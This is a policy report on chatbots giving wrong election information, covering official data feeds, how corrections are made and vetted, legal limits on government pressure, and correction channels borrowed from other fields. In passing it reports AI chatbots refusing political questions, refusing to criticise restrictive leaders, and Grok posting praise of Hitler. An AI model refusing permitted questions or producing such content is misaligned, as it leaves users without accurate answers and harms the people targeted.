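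Ordinary factual errors fall outside the reporting rules mainly because the rules cover severe harm in a single incident. A wrong deadline does a small, often unnoticed harm to many people. The 200 voters may never learn that the chatbot caused them to lose their votes, and no hospital record or insurance claim would show the loss.

Where a company has a duty to report, the time limits depend on what it knows. OpenAI can't tell from a chat that a patient followed the advice and collapsed two weeks later, so a hospital or medicines regulator that knows about the patient should put the injury at the top of its error report, with the evidence linking it to the answer. If the report documents only the wrong dose, and nobody has been harmed yet, the company has no incident to report under any of these laws.

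## Supplying official data before errors occur

An election office can rarely force a company to correct a wrong deadline, so it makes sense to try to prevent the error. The office, or an intermediary working with many offices, keeps the facts in a database that software can read, and the chatbot looks up the answer there when someone asks. In 2026, both OpenAI and Google used data from the nonprofit Democracy Works this way. This can work very well for dates and places, but there are many steps between the county office and the chatbot's answer, and a failure at any step can give the voter the wrong date.

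### Collecting and checking the data

The United States has no single official source for all its election information, so Democracy Works has to compile it. Its researchers start with state and local election websites and contact officials when a site is missing or unclear, according to its *Building Trust in Elections Data*. If officials are slow to confirm something, the researchers work out dates from state and local law and sometimes read local councils' notices and minutes. Because anyone can send an email that claims to come from a county clerk, the researchers check senders against the contact details on official websites, according to its *Our Research Process*.

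The researchers then put everything into a common format. Each place has an Open Civic Data Identifier, a standard code for a political area. The code for Harrison County, West Virginia, contains "state:wv/county:harrison", so software can't confuse it with Harrison County in Texas. Democracy Works' *Comprehensive Data for Thousands of Elections* shows that the format also lists separate deadlines for online, mail and in-person registration. A chatbot that uses Nevada's deadlines in this format is less likely to give the mail deadline as the only one.

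Researchers then verify the data, first by comparing several official sources where they can and then through two rounds of quality checks. State election offices also review the data for elections at state level and above, according to Democracy Works' *Our Research*, which mentions no similar review for local elections. Local elections, where official information is hardest to find, therefore probably get the least checking.

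Democracy Works tracks bills in every state and rechecks elections it has already researched, because rules change. Each entry includes its source and the dates when staff collected, reviewed and updated it, so a company could tell if an entry hadn't been reviewed since a court ruling.

### Getting the data into an answer

According to Democracy Works, a company's software requests the data through an interface, either for one address or for all upcoming elections in a state. The address matters most for polling places. States United argued that chatbots so often referred people to official lookup tools because no AI platform could match a voter's address to precinct maps in real time. A feed that accepts addresses removes that obstacle, as long as voters are willing to type in their home address and use the one where they are registered.

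Democracy Works' *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools* advises developers to ask for the user's state first, request fresh data for each live question and show the source. It warns against keeping copies for long and against letting the model paraphrase or summarise the data. It also discourages showing raw data without an explanation, so the model should add context to the facts the feed supplies.

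Even with this division, a chatbot could display the right deadline and then invent an exception in the next sentence. Democracy Works also offers a 40-page manual, but says the manual concentrates on what good answers look like rather than on how to get a model to produce them.

The product also has to detect which questions call for the official data. A company can leave this to the model or use a separate filter. Both will miss some indirectly worded questions, as the filters that block election topics do, and the model may then answer those questions from its weights.

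Companies also display the data differently. Some products answer from it directly, others use it to send voters to a page such as TurboVote, and some give the dates and link to a page for the next steps, according to Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026). ChatGPT gives the information in its answers, with links to official sources, and OpenAI says the feature works across languages. That could improve answers for Spanish speakers, since a date in a database doesn't depend on how much Spanish text about Arizona the model was trained on.

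### A polling place moves on Election Day

The feed covers emergency changes to voting locations and opening hours, according to Democracy Works (2026). Suppose a pipe bursts on the morning of 3 November in a school gym used as a polling place, and the county has to send voters elsewhere. The times below are invented.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 6:10 am | The pipe bursts, and poll workers call the county |
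| 6:40 am | The county moves voting to a nearby library |
| 7:05 am | The county updates its website and emails Democracy Works |
| 7:25 am | A researcher checks the sender's address and phones the county |
| 7:50 am | After a second check, Democracy Works publishes the library's address in the feed |
| 7:51 am | A voter asks a chatbot that requests live data, and gets the library's address with a link to the county's page |
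| 11:00 am | Another chatbot, which copies the data every six hours, replaces the copy it made at 5:00 |

If six voters an hour ask each chatbot about this polling place, the first chatbot sends about 7 people to the gym after the county's decision, and the second sends about 26. The six-hour copy accounts for 19 of those 26, far more than the delays at the county and Democracy Works account for. The county could also save up to 25 minutes by emailing as soon as it has chosen the library.

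Live data won't help people who asked the night before, so the county still needs to put a sign on the gym door. Even a voter who returns to last night's conversation and types "how late is it open?" might get an answer about the gym, because its address is already in the chat.

### Referrals, live answers and vote counts

In 2024 ChatGPT mostly referred voters to other sources. OpenAI reported that in the month before the election, roughly one million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org, the website of the secretaries of state. That figure doesn't measure how many people clicked through, and Democracy Works cites research showing that people rarely click a source link after reading an AI summary in search results. One big advantage of referrals is that OpenAI didn't need to know any deadlines, because CanIVote.org directs voters to their own state's information.

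The new feed saves voters a click, but it arrived late. OpenAI announced the partnership in May 2026 and said on 20 October that the feed was live. By then, registration had closed in at least 22 states. The feed could still help voters there with early voting, mail ballots and polling places, but it could hardly help with the registration deadline, which outside testers had been worried about since 2024. Google was somewhat earlier. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026), published on 9 September, announced tools in Search, AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app that use data from Democracy Works and from state and local governments.

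Both companies also used live vote counts from The Associated Press (AP), a news agency. ChatGPT showed them for the US and Brazil after polls closed. In 2024 it had only encouraged people to check news organisations such as the AP and Reuters, in about two million responses on Election Day and the day after.

Vote counts are in some ways easier to supply than voting rules. People expect counts to change on election night, so one that is ten minutes old isn't misleading if the time is shown beside it. A registration deadline looks permanent, and a voter has no reason to suspect that a court changed it yesterday. The AP's count is also unofficial, and election officials certify the result later. Its count is less useful in Brazil, where the electoral court publishes a national count, than in the United States, where no federal body does.

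There is little evidence yet on whether the voting feed made ChatGPT more accurate. Neither OpenAI nor Democracy Works appears to have published how often ChatGPT used the feed or how many errors remained. In the October test that McQue covered, about one in ten of ChatGPT's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, but many of those answers may predate the feed.

A better test would compare ChatGPT's answers in the weeks before and after the launch with those of a chatbot that gained no new data in the same period. The answers that Innovating for the Public Good collected might make this possible.

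Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a 2024 experiment with a similar product, an AI voter guide based on data from Ballotpedia, a nonprofit election encyclopedia. The study included 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, and those who used the guide rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. But people who need to ask for a fact can't easily judge whether the answer is right, so the ratings are better evidence of trust than of accuracy. The researchers are now working with VoteMate, an assistant that also uses data from Democracy Works.

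Even a perfect feed of voting rules would cover only part of what people ask. About 8% of US adults used chatbots for election information, and most of them wanted to know about candidates or issues, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026). Democracy Works gets its candidate data from Ballotpedia, which could help with the incomplete lists that States United found, but a list of names doesn't include the candidates' positions.

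### How a feed can fail

A feed of official data passes on any errors in that data. Lincoln County's election office, for example, gave voters the wrong ballot instructions, which it had received from the state. Checking the county's instructions against the state's would not have caught the error, because the two matched.

Dates that researchers work out from legislation can also be wrong, because a court may have suspended the law or a temporary act may have replaced it. Democracy Works' second check should catch some of these errors, but very recent changes are easy to miss.

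The feed may not cover some questions. Democracy Works lists dates for elections, early voting, registration, and requesting and returning mail ballots. It doesn't list Arizona's deadline for fixing a mismatched signature, though the written guidance may include it. An Arizona office should therefore check its own entry before relying on the feed to correct an error about that deadline.

Coverage also has gaps in small places. When Democracy Works announced its partnership with OpenAI, it said that it covers elections in jurisdictions with more than 5,000 people, but on its research page, it gives the usual minimum as 5,000 voters. A town of 6,000 people with 4,500 eligible voters would meet the first threshold but not the second. Democracy Works has often added smaller places with at least 100 TurboVote users. By the Census Bureau's count, about three quarters of US towns and cities have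 fewer than 5,000 people, though only a small share of Americans live in them. Voters in these places are still covered for state and federal elections, so the gap mainly affects votes for a town council or school board.

When there is no entry, the product should make that clear and link to the local office. If it switches to an ordinary web search without notice, the voter can't tell that the answer is now based on weaker evidence.

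Access to the model also doesn't include the feed. OpenAI promised in January 2024 to direct voters to CanIVote.org, but when Angwin and colleagues queried GPT-4 through the developer interface that month, none of its answers mentioned the site. A firm that builds a voting assistant on an OpenAI model today may need its own access to Democracy Works' data.

### Official feeds in other fields

Election offices could copy the format that the US National Weather Service uses for its warnings. The service publishes them through a free interface, using an international standard called the Common Alerting Protocol. Each warning has an area, a start time and an expiry time, and a later message can update or cancel it. If a court extended a registration deadline while an appeal was pending, a similar expiry time could force software to check again before repeating the new date.

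The Federal Emergency Management Agency runs a system that relays alerts from many state and local authorities. Officials need approval and training to use it, and the system checks a digital signature on each message. These safeguards address the problem Democracy Works has with emails from county clerks, but they can't protect against a mistake by an approved sender. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones a false warning of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had no message ready for a false alarm.

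Drug labels are harder to use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers label data through openFDA. Labels for methotrexate tablets warn that people have died after mistakenly taking the drug daily, and a chatbot given that warning would be much less likely to recommend a daily dose. But the right dose depends on the patient and the disease, and a British patient needs British guidance. The FDA also tells openFDA users not to rely on the data for decisions about medical care.

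Some agencies now build interfaces for AI systems. The US Census Bureau has released software that connects models to its statistics through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking AI models to outside data and tools. The Government Publishing Office offers a similar connection to federal laws and other official documents. With these tools, a model doesn't have to find the right web page for a number, but it can still retrieve the wrong table or quote a preliminary estimate that the agency later revised.

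### One intermediary or ten thousand offices

If each of the roughly 10,000 US election jurisdictions supplied data separately to the seven chatbots in the October test, they would need 70,000 connections. With one intermediary, they would need 10,007. Most county offices could never manage separate connections to every chatbot, and Democracy Works makes the same argument for its own role as an intermediary.

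When several AI companies rely on the same data supplier, one mistake can spread widely. A wrong date in Democracy Works' database could appear in ChatGPT, in Google's products and on TurboVote, where Claude's banner sends voters. Someone who checked ChatGPT's answer against Gemini's would see the same wrong date twice and reasonably take it as confirmation. The database would also be an especially valuable target for attackers.

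An election office that finds a wrong entry in Democracy Works' data can call Democracy Works once instead of sending a report to every company. Products that request live data will have the right answer as soon as Democracy Works changes the entry. That could take hours, whereas the fastest documented correction of a chatbot took days.

The intermediary can also disappear or change its priorities. Democracy Works depends on donations and on fees from the organisations that use its data. Google relies on Democracy Works, which in turn uses Google's Civic Information API to find the codes that match elections to places. Google can withdraw this free service, as it did in 2025 with the part that listed elected officials.

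The Voting Information Project offers a partial alternative. According to Google's *What is the Civic Information API?*, the project is a partnership of state election officials, foundations and technology companies in which officials can publish and verify their data directly and other partners collect the rest from official sources. A company could compare the data officials publish there with Democracy Works' entries and investigate any differences before voters see them.

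For most offices, using an intermediary is clearly better than dealing with every company. But companies shouldn't use the intermediary as their only source for dates that could keep someone from voting if they are wrong. An election office should also check its own entry before every election and after every rule change.

### What officials can do with their own websites

Many chatbots still search the web, so an office's own pages matter even if a feed exists. States United recommends clear language, pages that work on phones, consistent web addresses and structured data markup. Markup consists of labels in a page's code that visitors don't see. It can identify "5 October 2026" as a registration deadline, so software doesn't have to infer this from the surrounding text.

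Several errors from earlier tests suggest more specific changes. The office should put the deadline and its exceptions in the same sentence, so that a chatbot that extracts only one sentence doesn't omit the exceptions. It should include the year in every date, remove old PDFs or redirect them to the current page, and avoid publishing a rule only as an image. After a court ruling, it should update the main page as well as issue a press release. It should check that its security settings don't block the software that AI companies use to read websites.

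When offices publish nothing that software can read, the software relies on other people's pages. Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) calls this lack of official data a "data void" and warns that false information can fill it. Democracy Works' chief executive, Luis Lozada, argues in States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) that data from the responsible jurisdiction reduces this risk.

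In results from May 2026, major AI models incorrectly answered 31% of questions about election procedures or redistricting. *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* attributes these errors to missing official data. That is probably part of the explanation, but Democracy Works supplies such data and has an interest in the claim. In the June test, GPT-5.5 cited government sites almost exclusively and still gave Arizona's old signature rule.

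States United also suggests that officials place explanations of election rules with news outlets. News organisations supplied 521 of the 3,481 links in its 2026 study, or 15%, so chatbots clearly use them as sources. States United says it did not test whether more coverage would improve the answers, and its study didn't compare websites with and without markup. News coverage could also make answers worse when a rule changes, because an election office can edit its own page within minutes but can't update newspaper articles that give the old rule.

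## Deciding whose corrections to accept

An election office can change its own website, but when it asks an AI company to change a chatbot's answer, someone at the company has to decide whether to believe the request. A channel that lets a county clerk correct a deadline could also let a governor remove an embarrassing answer, and both officials would say the old answer was wrong. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general complained of "factually inaccurate" answers from chatbots that had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

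### Whether officials should get priority

A company could review officials' error reports first and require less proof for them. The argument for this is based on officials' responsibilities. If a chatbot and a county clerk give different closing times, poll workers follow the clerk, so voters need the clerk's answer. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, told ABC News that the most trusted source is the people who administer elections. But setting polling hours doesn't make an office more credible about how long the queues were at the last election.

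Officials also need speed, because a report in the public queue may not be read until after the polls close. But a false correction would spread just as fast. The company can limit that risk by first making a change that does little harm if the request is false, such as linking to the county's page while someone checks the request.

Knowledge is another reason to accept someone's corrections. A clerk knows that a polling place has flooded before any website reports it. People outside government also have useful knowledge, and a channel open only to governments would have excluded the British Liver Trust, which objected to the range Google gave for liver tests.

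The arguments against giving priority to officials' corrections are at least as serious. Officials make mistakes, as North Carolina's county boards apparently did when they told some voters they had registered too late. But the company doesn't have to take an official's word, since it can usually check a date against the law in a few minutes.

Officials also have interests of their own. Many American election officials are themselves elected, and some oversee contests in which they are candidates. They would find it hard to gain much from supplying a false deadline, because opponents and journalists would soon notice it. That scrutiny is a good safeguard for dates and places, but a poor one when an official asks for an AI system to stop mentioning a botched count.

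Censorship is the hardest objection to answer, because officials who find that companies do what they ask will probably ask for more. But Free Press, a US advocacy group, argues that government should be able to give companies factual information when problems such as threats to election integrity arise. Officials already contact companies privately, so a public channel with written limits might leave less room for pressure. It would help only if companies insisted on making the private requests visible too.

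### What US law says about official pressure

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts how far officials can push companies to suppress speech. The Supreme Court decided two cases about this in 2024.

In one of them, two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had pressed platforms to act against false posts about COVID-19 and elections. White House officials, for instance, had called for more action on vaccine misinformation, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had flagged example posts. Lower courts ordered officials to stop coercing or significantly encouraging platforms to suppress protected speech.

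In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court reversed that order 6–3 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their speech because of something a defendant did. Their evidence was weak, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to restrict the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts and had started doing so before most of the contacts with officials.

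The majority in *Murthy v. Missouri* did not decide whether the officials had violated the Constitution. Alito (2024), dissenting with two colleagues, thought that one of the users did have standing and that the pressure on Facebook was coercive, even though it was subtler than an open threat.

*Murthy* would make it hard for chatbot users to challenge official pressure, because someone who asks ChatGPT a question is mostly a listener. The plaintiffs in that case also claimed a right to hear other people's speech, and the majority called that theory "startlingly broad". If an official secretly persuaded OpenAI to change an answer, OpenAI might be the only party with a realistic chance of suing.

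The other case, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), was about threats. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, had offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency on unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if true. In July 2025 an appeals court nevertheless found Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

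Officials are still free to argue for a correction. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) distinguishes attempts to "convince" from attempts to "coerce". To tell them apart, judges look at the official's power over the company, the wording of the message and how the company reacted.

A third decision, the US Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms moderate content. The majority wrote that a state can't interfere with private speech just to produce what it considers a better political balance. It is less certain that a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do.

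The Trump administration has since settled several cases about government pressure under President Biden. In March 2026 it ended the *Murthy* lawsuit by agreeing to a *Consent Decree* in the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana. For ten years, the decree bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from threatening five social media platforms with punishment to get the plaintiffs' posts removed or suppressed. All three may still give the platforms information and say publicly that a post is wrong.

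In April the State Department accepted wider limits on its support for tools meant to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' speech. In May the Justice Department (2026) announced another settlement, in a case about pressure on Twitter.

DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, points out that no court found that Biden's officials ran a censorship programme, although supporters have cited the March and April consent decrees as proof that they did. The new administration largely agreed with the people suing it, so nobody had to prove the claims. The March decree doesn't cover AI chatbots or bind state or county election offices.

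### How an election office can ask

A county election office can safely tell OpenAI that a registration deadline is wrong, because the office doesn't regulate OpenAI and the company can ignore the message. The invented Nevada report counts as a request because it included a requested reply date but no threat of a penalty.

A company would take the same message more seriously from a state attorney general, who can sue. An attorney general may enforce a law that the company has broken, but it is a problem when an official uses an unrelated investigation as leverage, as Vullo allegedly did.

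States have more room to regulate statements about voting procedures than political opinions. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements. A chatbot's mistake is probably unintentional, though, so an election office would do better to request a correction than to threaten legal action.

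CISA used to pass reports of false election posts to social media companies, typically adding that it would take no action, favourable or unfavourable, based on what the company decided. An election office could include the same statement in its correction requests. It should also supply the right answer instead of only asking the company to remove the wrong one, since both 2024 cases were about suppressing speech.

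### When officials object to opinions

Unlike someone reporting a wrong deadline, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, objected to how chatbots answered when asked to rank the five most recent presidents by their record on antisemitism. According to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Trump last. Bailey wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft, although his office did not list Microsoft's Copilot among the chatbots that ranked Trump last.

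Bailey said the rankings ignored objective facts, such as Trump's decision to move the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. He demanded the companies' internal records on how they select and curate their systems' inputs, and suggested the companies might have broken Missouri's consumer protection law.

The embassy did move, so a chatbot that denied it would need correcting, but how much the move should count in a ranking is a matter of opinion. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that Bailey couldn't use the threat of a consumer protection case to change how companies' products rank Trump. In *Murthy*, Missouri had itself complained that officials were pressuring companies.

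Companies might give in to officials regardless of the law. Evelyn Douek of Stanford told Platformer that the legal rule doesn't matter if companies have political reasons to appease officials. Those reasons can be strong. Bernard recalls that Trump threatened to jail Mark Zuckerberg after Zuckerberg and his wife made a politically neutral donation toward running the 2020 election.

On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara ordered a block on some of Grok's content over alleged insults to President Erdoğan, to the founder of modern Turkey and to religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). A legal expert quoted in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) said officials had identified about 50 posts. Grok remained available in Turkey.

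Grok's developer, xAI, was removing inappropriate posts, according to a statement on Grok's account. But Grok had also been praising Hitler around that time, so xAI had other reasons to remove posts, and it is hard to know how much the Turkish order mattered.

In September a second order targeted Grok's whole X account on grounds of national security and public order. When Bianet reported it, the court's name was still secret and X had not complied. Neither order required a correction. An insult has no correct version to replace it with, so a court can only order its removal.

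The US government's chatbot on America.gov, launched on 29 September 2026, at first contradicted Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election. It then stopped answering some political questions, including ones about past elections, though it still contradicted some of his other claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Lotz reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026) that some users got answers while others got refusals.

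That led to speculation that the administration had interfered. It may have, but a cautious filter could produce the same pattern. Unlike the ranking of presidents, the result of the 2020 election is on public record, so a politician's objection doesn't make it an open question.

Outsiders can rarely find out what governments have asked for. In summer 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which advises the company on content decisions, filed freedom of information requests in five countries about official influence on chatbots. Board member Asare-Kyei (2026) reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box* that all were declined.

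The refusals don't show that any government applied pressure. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) covers a study that found major AI models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders, but that doesn't show pressure either, because the companies' own caution could explain it. Still, AI companies will have to disclose the requests governments make if the governments won't.

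### Less federal help for election offices

A trusted intermediary could help a small election office reach a company. CISA once did this for social media by forwarding reports of false posts, but it stopped in mid-2022, well before the Trump administration cut the agency's election work.

According to Sen. Mark Warner's office in *Ahead of Midterm Elections, Warner Presses DHS* (2026), the administration fired more than a third of CISA's career staff in early 2025 and halted all its election security work. In April 2026 it proposed eliminating the entire budget for that work, including funding for the information-sharing programme for state election officials and for the advisers who work with states. Warner is a Democrat and a critic of the administration, but he also cites state and local officials who said CISA no longer gave them the training and information it used to.

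The cuts probably made it harder for a county clerk to find out whom to contact about a chatbot error, or to learn that another state had found the same error. National associations of election officials can fill some of that gap, and small offices will depend on them most. The cuts don't seem to have closed a federal route for reporting chatbot errors, because there is no sign that one existed.

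Rebuilding a federal intermediary would have its own risks. The Constitution gives states the main responsibility for running elections, and Warner warns in his letter against attempts to "nationalize" them. If every correction went through a federal agency, the agency could also delay the ones it disliked. Companies should therefore rely on such an agency only to relay corrections, and confirm each one with the state or county responsible.

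### Testing four criteria on hard cases

A company could ask four questions before prioritizing a correction. Does the requesting body have legal responsibility for the fact? Can anyone check the correction against a public record? Is the correction narrow? Will the request be disclosed? The table applies these questions to five invented cases and to Missouri's complaint.

| Request | Responsible for this fact? | Matches a public record? | Narrow? | Disclosed? | Response |
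|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A county extends its polling hours | Yes | Yes, a court order | Yes | Yes | Accept at once |
| A health agency changes a disputed vaccine recommendation | Only for its own recommendation | Yes, for the recommendation | Only if limited to that | Yes | Report the change and who disagrees |
| Two agencies give different ballot deadlines | Both claim to be | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Give the safer date and mention the dispute |
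| An office repeats its own mistaken notice | Yes | Matches the notice but not the law | Yes | Yes | Ask the office before changing anything |
| An impostor poses as a county clerk | No | No | Yes | Probably not | Withhold the change and contact the county |
| Missouri objects to a ranking of presidents | No | No | No | Yes | Decline |

Missouri announced its complaint in a press release, so public disclosure alone isn't enough to justify accepting a correction. Legal responsibility shouldn't always be required, because the British Liver Trust had good evidence without it. A company should consider reports like the Trust's, but check the evidence before acting on them. These criteria apply to voluntary corrections, and a company may have to obey a valid court order whether or not it meets them.

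Suppose voting machines fail in one county on the morning of Election Day, a judge keeps the polls open until 9 pm instead of 8, and the clerk sends the order to the AI company. This is the easiest case, but a correction that gave only the new closing time would be incomplete. Under federal law, people who can vote in a federal election only because of the extension must use provisional ballots, which officials keep separate. The correction should include that rule and apply only to that county on that day.

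In December 2025 the CDC stopped recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth, while the American Academy of Pediatrics continued to recommend it. The CDC is the authority on its own recommendations, so a chatbot that presented the CDC's old advice as current would need correcting. But the CDC has no legal power to decide whether the vaccine benefits a newborn, so if it asked a company to remove the pediatricians' advice, the company should refuse.

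If a parent asks "Should my baby get it?", the answer should still explain the evidence and why the two bodies disagree, as well as giving their recommendations. The four questions don't cover how to weigh that evidence, so a company would need medical experts to do it.

Two agencies may disagree. Suppose a state election board says that mail ballots can arrive up to three days after Election Day, but a county says they must arrive by Election Day. The company should check whether a statute or court order settles the matter. Until the company knows, its chatbot can say that the offices disagree and tell voters to get their ballots in by Election Day, which works under either rule.

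The cautious answer can do harm. If a federal department said voters needed proof of citizenship and the state said they didn't, telling everyone to bring proof could discourage eligible voters who don't have it from voting. In that case the chatbot should explain the dispute and direct people to the state office that runs the election.

An office's own notice shouldn't count as the public record if there is a statute or court order behind it. The wrong ballot instructions in Lincoln County, Montana, would have passed a careless check because the county was responsible for them and they matched the state's. To check them properly, a company would have had to read the law on how to mark and return a ballot.

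If the notice and the law conflict, the company should contact the office and hold the correction until it hears back. It shouldn't silently replace the office's rule with its own reading of the law, because that reading could be wrong. In the meantime, the chatbot can tell voters about the conflict and give them the office's phone number.

Suppose an impostor emails a company on Election Day, claiming to be a county clerk, and says the polls will close at 6 pm because of a power cut. The request is narrow, and a real clerk would be responsible for announcing the change. An attacker might choose an emergency because the county's website would be slow to show even a real change.

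A phone call from the supposed clerk wouldn't prove much either. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, voters received robocalls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The company should call the county at a number listed on the county's official website. If nobody answers, the chatbot can stop giving a closing time and link to the county's page until someone confirms the hours.

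## Designing a standing correction channel

A county clerk who needs an AI system to correct a poll closing time on Election Day has no time to search for the right person at the company. The company will also struggle to judge the request if it has never dealt with that county. Both problems are easier to solve months earlier, when the two sides can agree whom to call, how quickly the company will act and how the clerk will learn the result. No AI company appears to run a channel like this for factual errors, but software security, online moderation and medicine have had similar ones for years.

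### Software flaws and the 90-day limit

Anyone who finds a security flaw in a program can report it privately to the company that makes the program. In coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps the details secret while the company prepares a fix, commonly for up to 90 days, and then publishes them. Finders set this limit themselves, without a law requiring it. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, introduced its deadline because many fixes had been taking more than six months. By July 2025, companies had met the deadline for 95.5% of the flaws the team had reported under it, counting short extensions.

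CERT/CC, which passes reports to software makers, tells the people who found a flaw about significant changes in the case, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. It normally publishes the flaw after 45 days whether or not a fix exists, and it posts the maker's statement even if the maker disputes the problem.

These limits are getting shorter because AI now helps attackers find the same flaws quickly. Project Zero will cut its limit to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028 (Silvanovich, *Policy and Disclosure*, 2026). From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws it finds in other people's software and 45 days for the rest (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

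The people who have to fix the flaws are struggling to keep up. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects, which had acknowledged 3,635 and fixed 629, though some of the reports were only days old. Software makers also warned Project Zero that a very tight deadline could push its reports ahead of more serious ones from other people. They told Silvanovich that some makers might even give up on deadlines they couldn't meet.

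An election office could also set companies a fixed deadline, but it would need to be shorter. Even a 30-day limit on a report sent on 5 October 2026 would have expired on 4 November, the day after the election. The office should also publish the right registration deadline at once, even though it then has less to threaten the company with. Companies want to fix security flaws before they are published because publication can help attackers, whereas publishing the right registration deadline helps voters immediately.

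### Trusted flaggers

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators can give "trusted flagger" status to organisations with expertise in a particular kind of illegal content. Online platforms must give these organisations' notices priority and decide on them "without undue delay" (Radel-Cormann, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*, 2026). That phrase sets no specific deadline. The platform still has to check whether the content is illegal (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines*, 2026).

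By 6 November 2026, there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 EU countries, including child protection hotlines, consumer groups and anti-piracy firms (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*). They must publish annual reports, and a regulator can revoke their status after giving them a chance to respond.

*There is literally zero funding* (2026) found that platforms act faster and more often on trusted flaggers' notices. But flaggers bear extra costs, have to use a different reporting channel for each platform, and get little feedback from platforms or regulators. Public records of platforms' decisions also document the flaggers' work poorly, so outsiders can't easily judge it.

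Giving state agencies priority can also draw objections. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, seek trusted flagger status so that it could report smugglers' posts. Jahangir reports that a coalition of 28 rights organisations asked the Commission to withdraw the plan because they feared it would weaken the Act's safeguards against government overreach. A correction channel for election offices would face the same objection from the start, because it would give government bodies priority.

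Flagging illegal content on platforms is a poor model for correcting factual errors in chatbots, mainly because a wrong deadline usually isn't illegal. Flaggers also ask platforms to remove a specific post, whereas a chatbot's wrong date has to be replaced with the right one.

### Side effects of medicines

Medicine regulators accept reports from almost anyone. In Britain, patients, carers and health professionals can all report a suspected side effect through the Yellow Card scheme, and they don't have to prove that the drug caused it. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction.

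Drug companies have stricter duties. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must report it to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days. No comparable rule requires an AI company to tell anyone about a dangerous deadline that a user reports to it.

Patients and doctors who report a drug reaction usually get an acknowledgement, and regulators publish summary data, but they may never learn whether their report led to a new warning. The best-known weakness is under-reporting. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of about 94%. If voters report wrong AI answers as rarely, a company that waits for complaints will miss most of its errors.

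Regulators need many reports about a drug because one patient's rash could have other causes. They look for reactions that appear more often with one drug than with others, which can take months or years. When an AI system gives a wrong legal deadline, checking one answer against the statute is enough to prove the error, so waiting for a pattern would only delay the correction.

### What people have asked AI companies to do

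Most published proposals about AI and elections deal with deepfakes and other misuse by people who set out to deceive voters. Watermarks and account bans can help against such misuse, but not when the chatbot itself gives an honest voter the wrong date.

Harper (2024) makes 22 recommendations in *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers*, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology. Many, such as banning realistic fakes of politicians and restricting tools that clone voices, concern misuse. Others would reduce false answers by having companies test their models on common election questions in several languages, put a reporting button in the chat, and send voters to official state and local sites.

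The last of Harper's 22 recommendations comes closest to a correction channel. Under it, companies would build relationships with election administrators so that officials could report "concerns about model behavior or chat responses". Harper also recommends a way to bring urgent problems to a company's leaders, but describes it in only one sentence. The appeals Harper recommends are for users whose requests a company has blocked, not for officials whose corrections it has refused.

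In March 2026, Senator Mark Warner asked companies including Adobe and Anthropic for "rapid-response" channels to help journalists and civil society groups find out whether AI had made a picture or recording (Warner, 2026). He also asked for a way for victims of impersonation to report it. The letters to Adobe and Anthropic don't ask for any way to correct a chatbot's own answers, which limits their relevance here.

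In June 2026, 24 organisations signed a letter, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), asking for labels on AI-generated content and limits on its use in political campaigns. They also asked for an easy way to report false election information, a public policy on how companies will respond, and published details of any special channel for election administrators. Publishing those details would take little effort and be useful, because a county clerk can't use a channel that only a few national associations know about.

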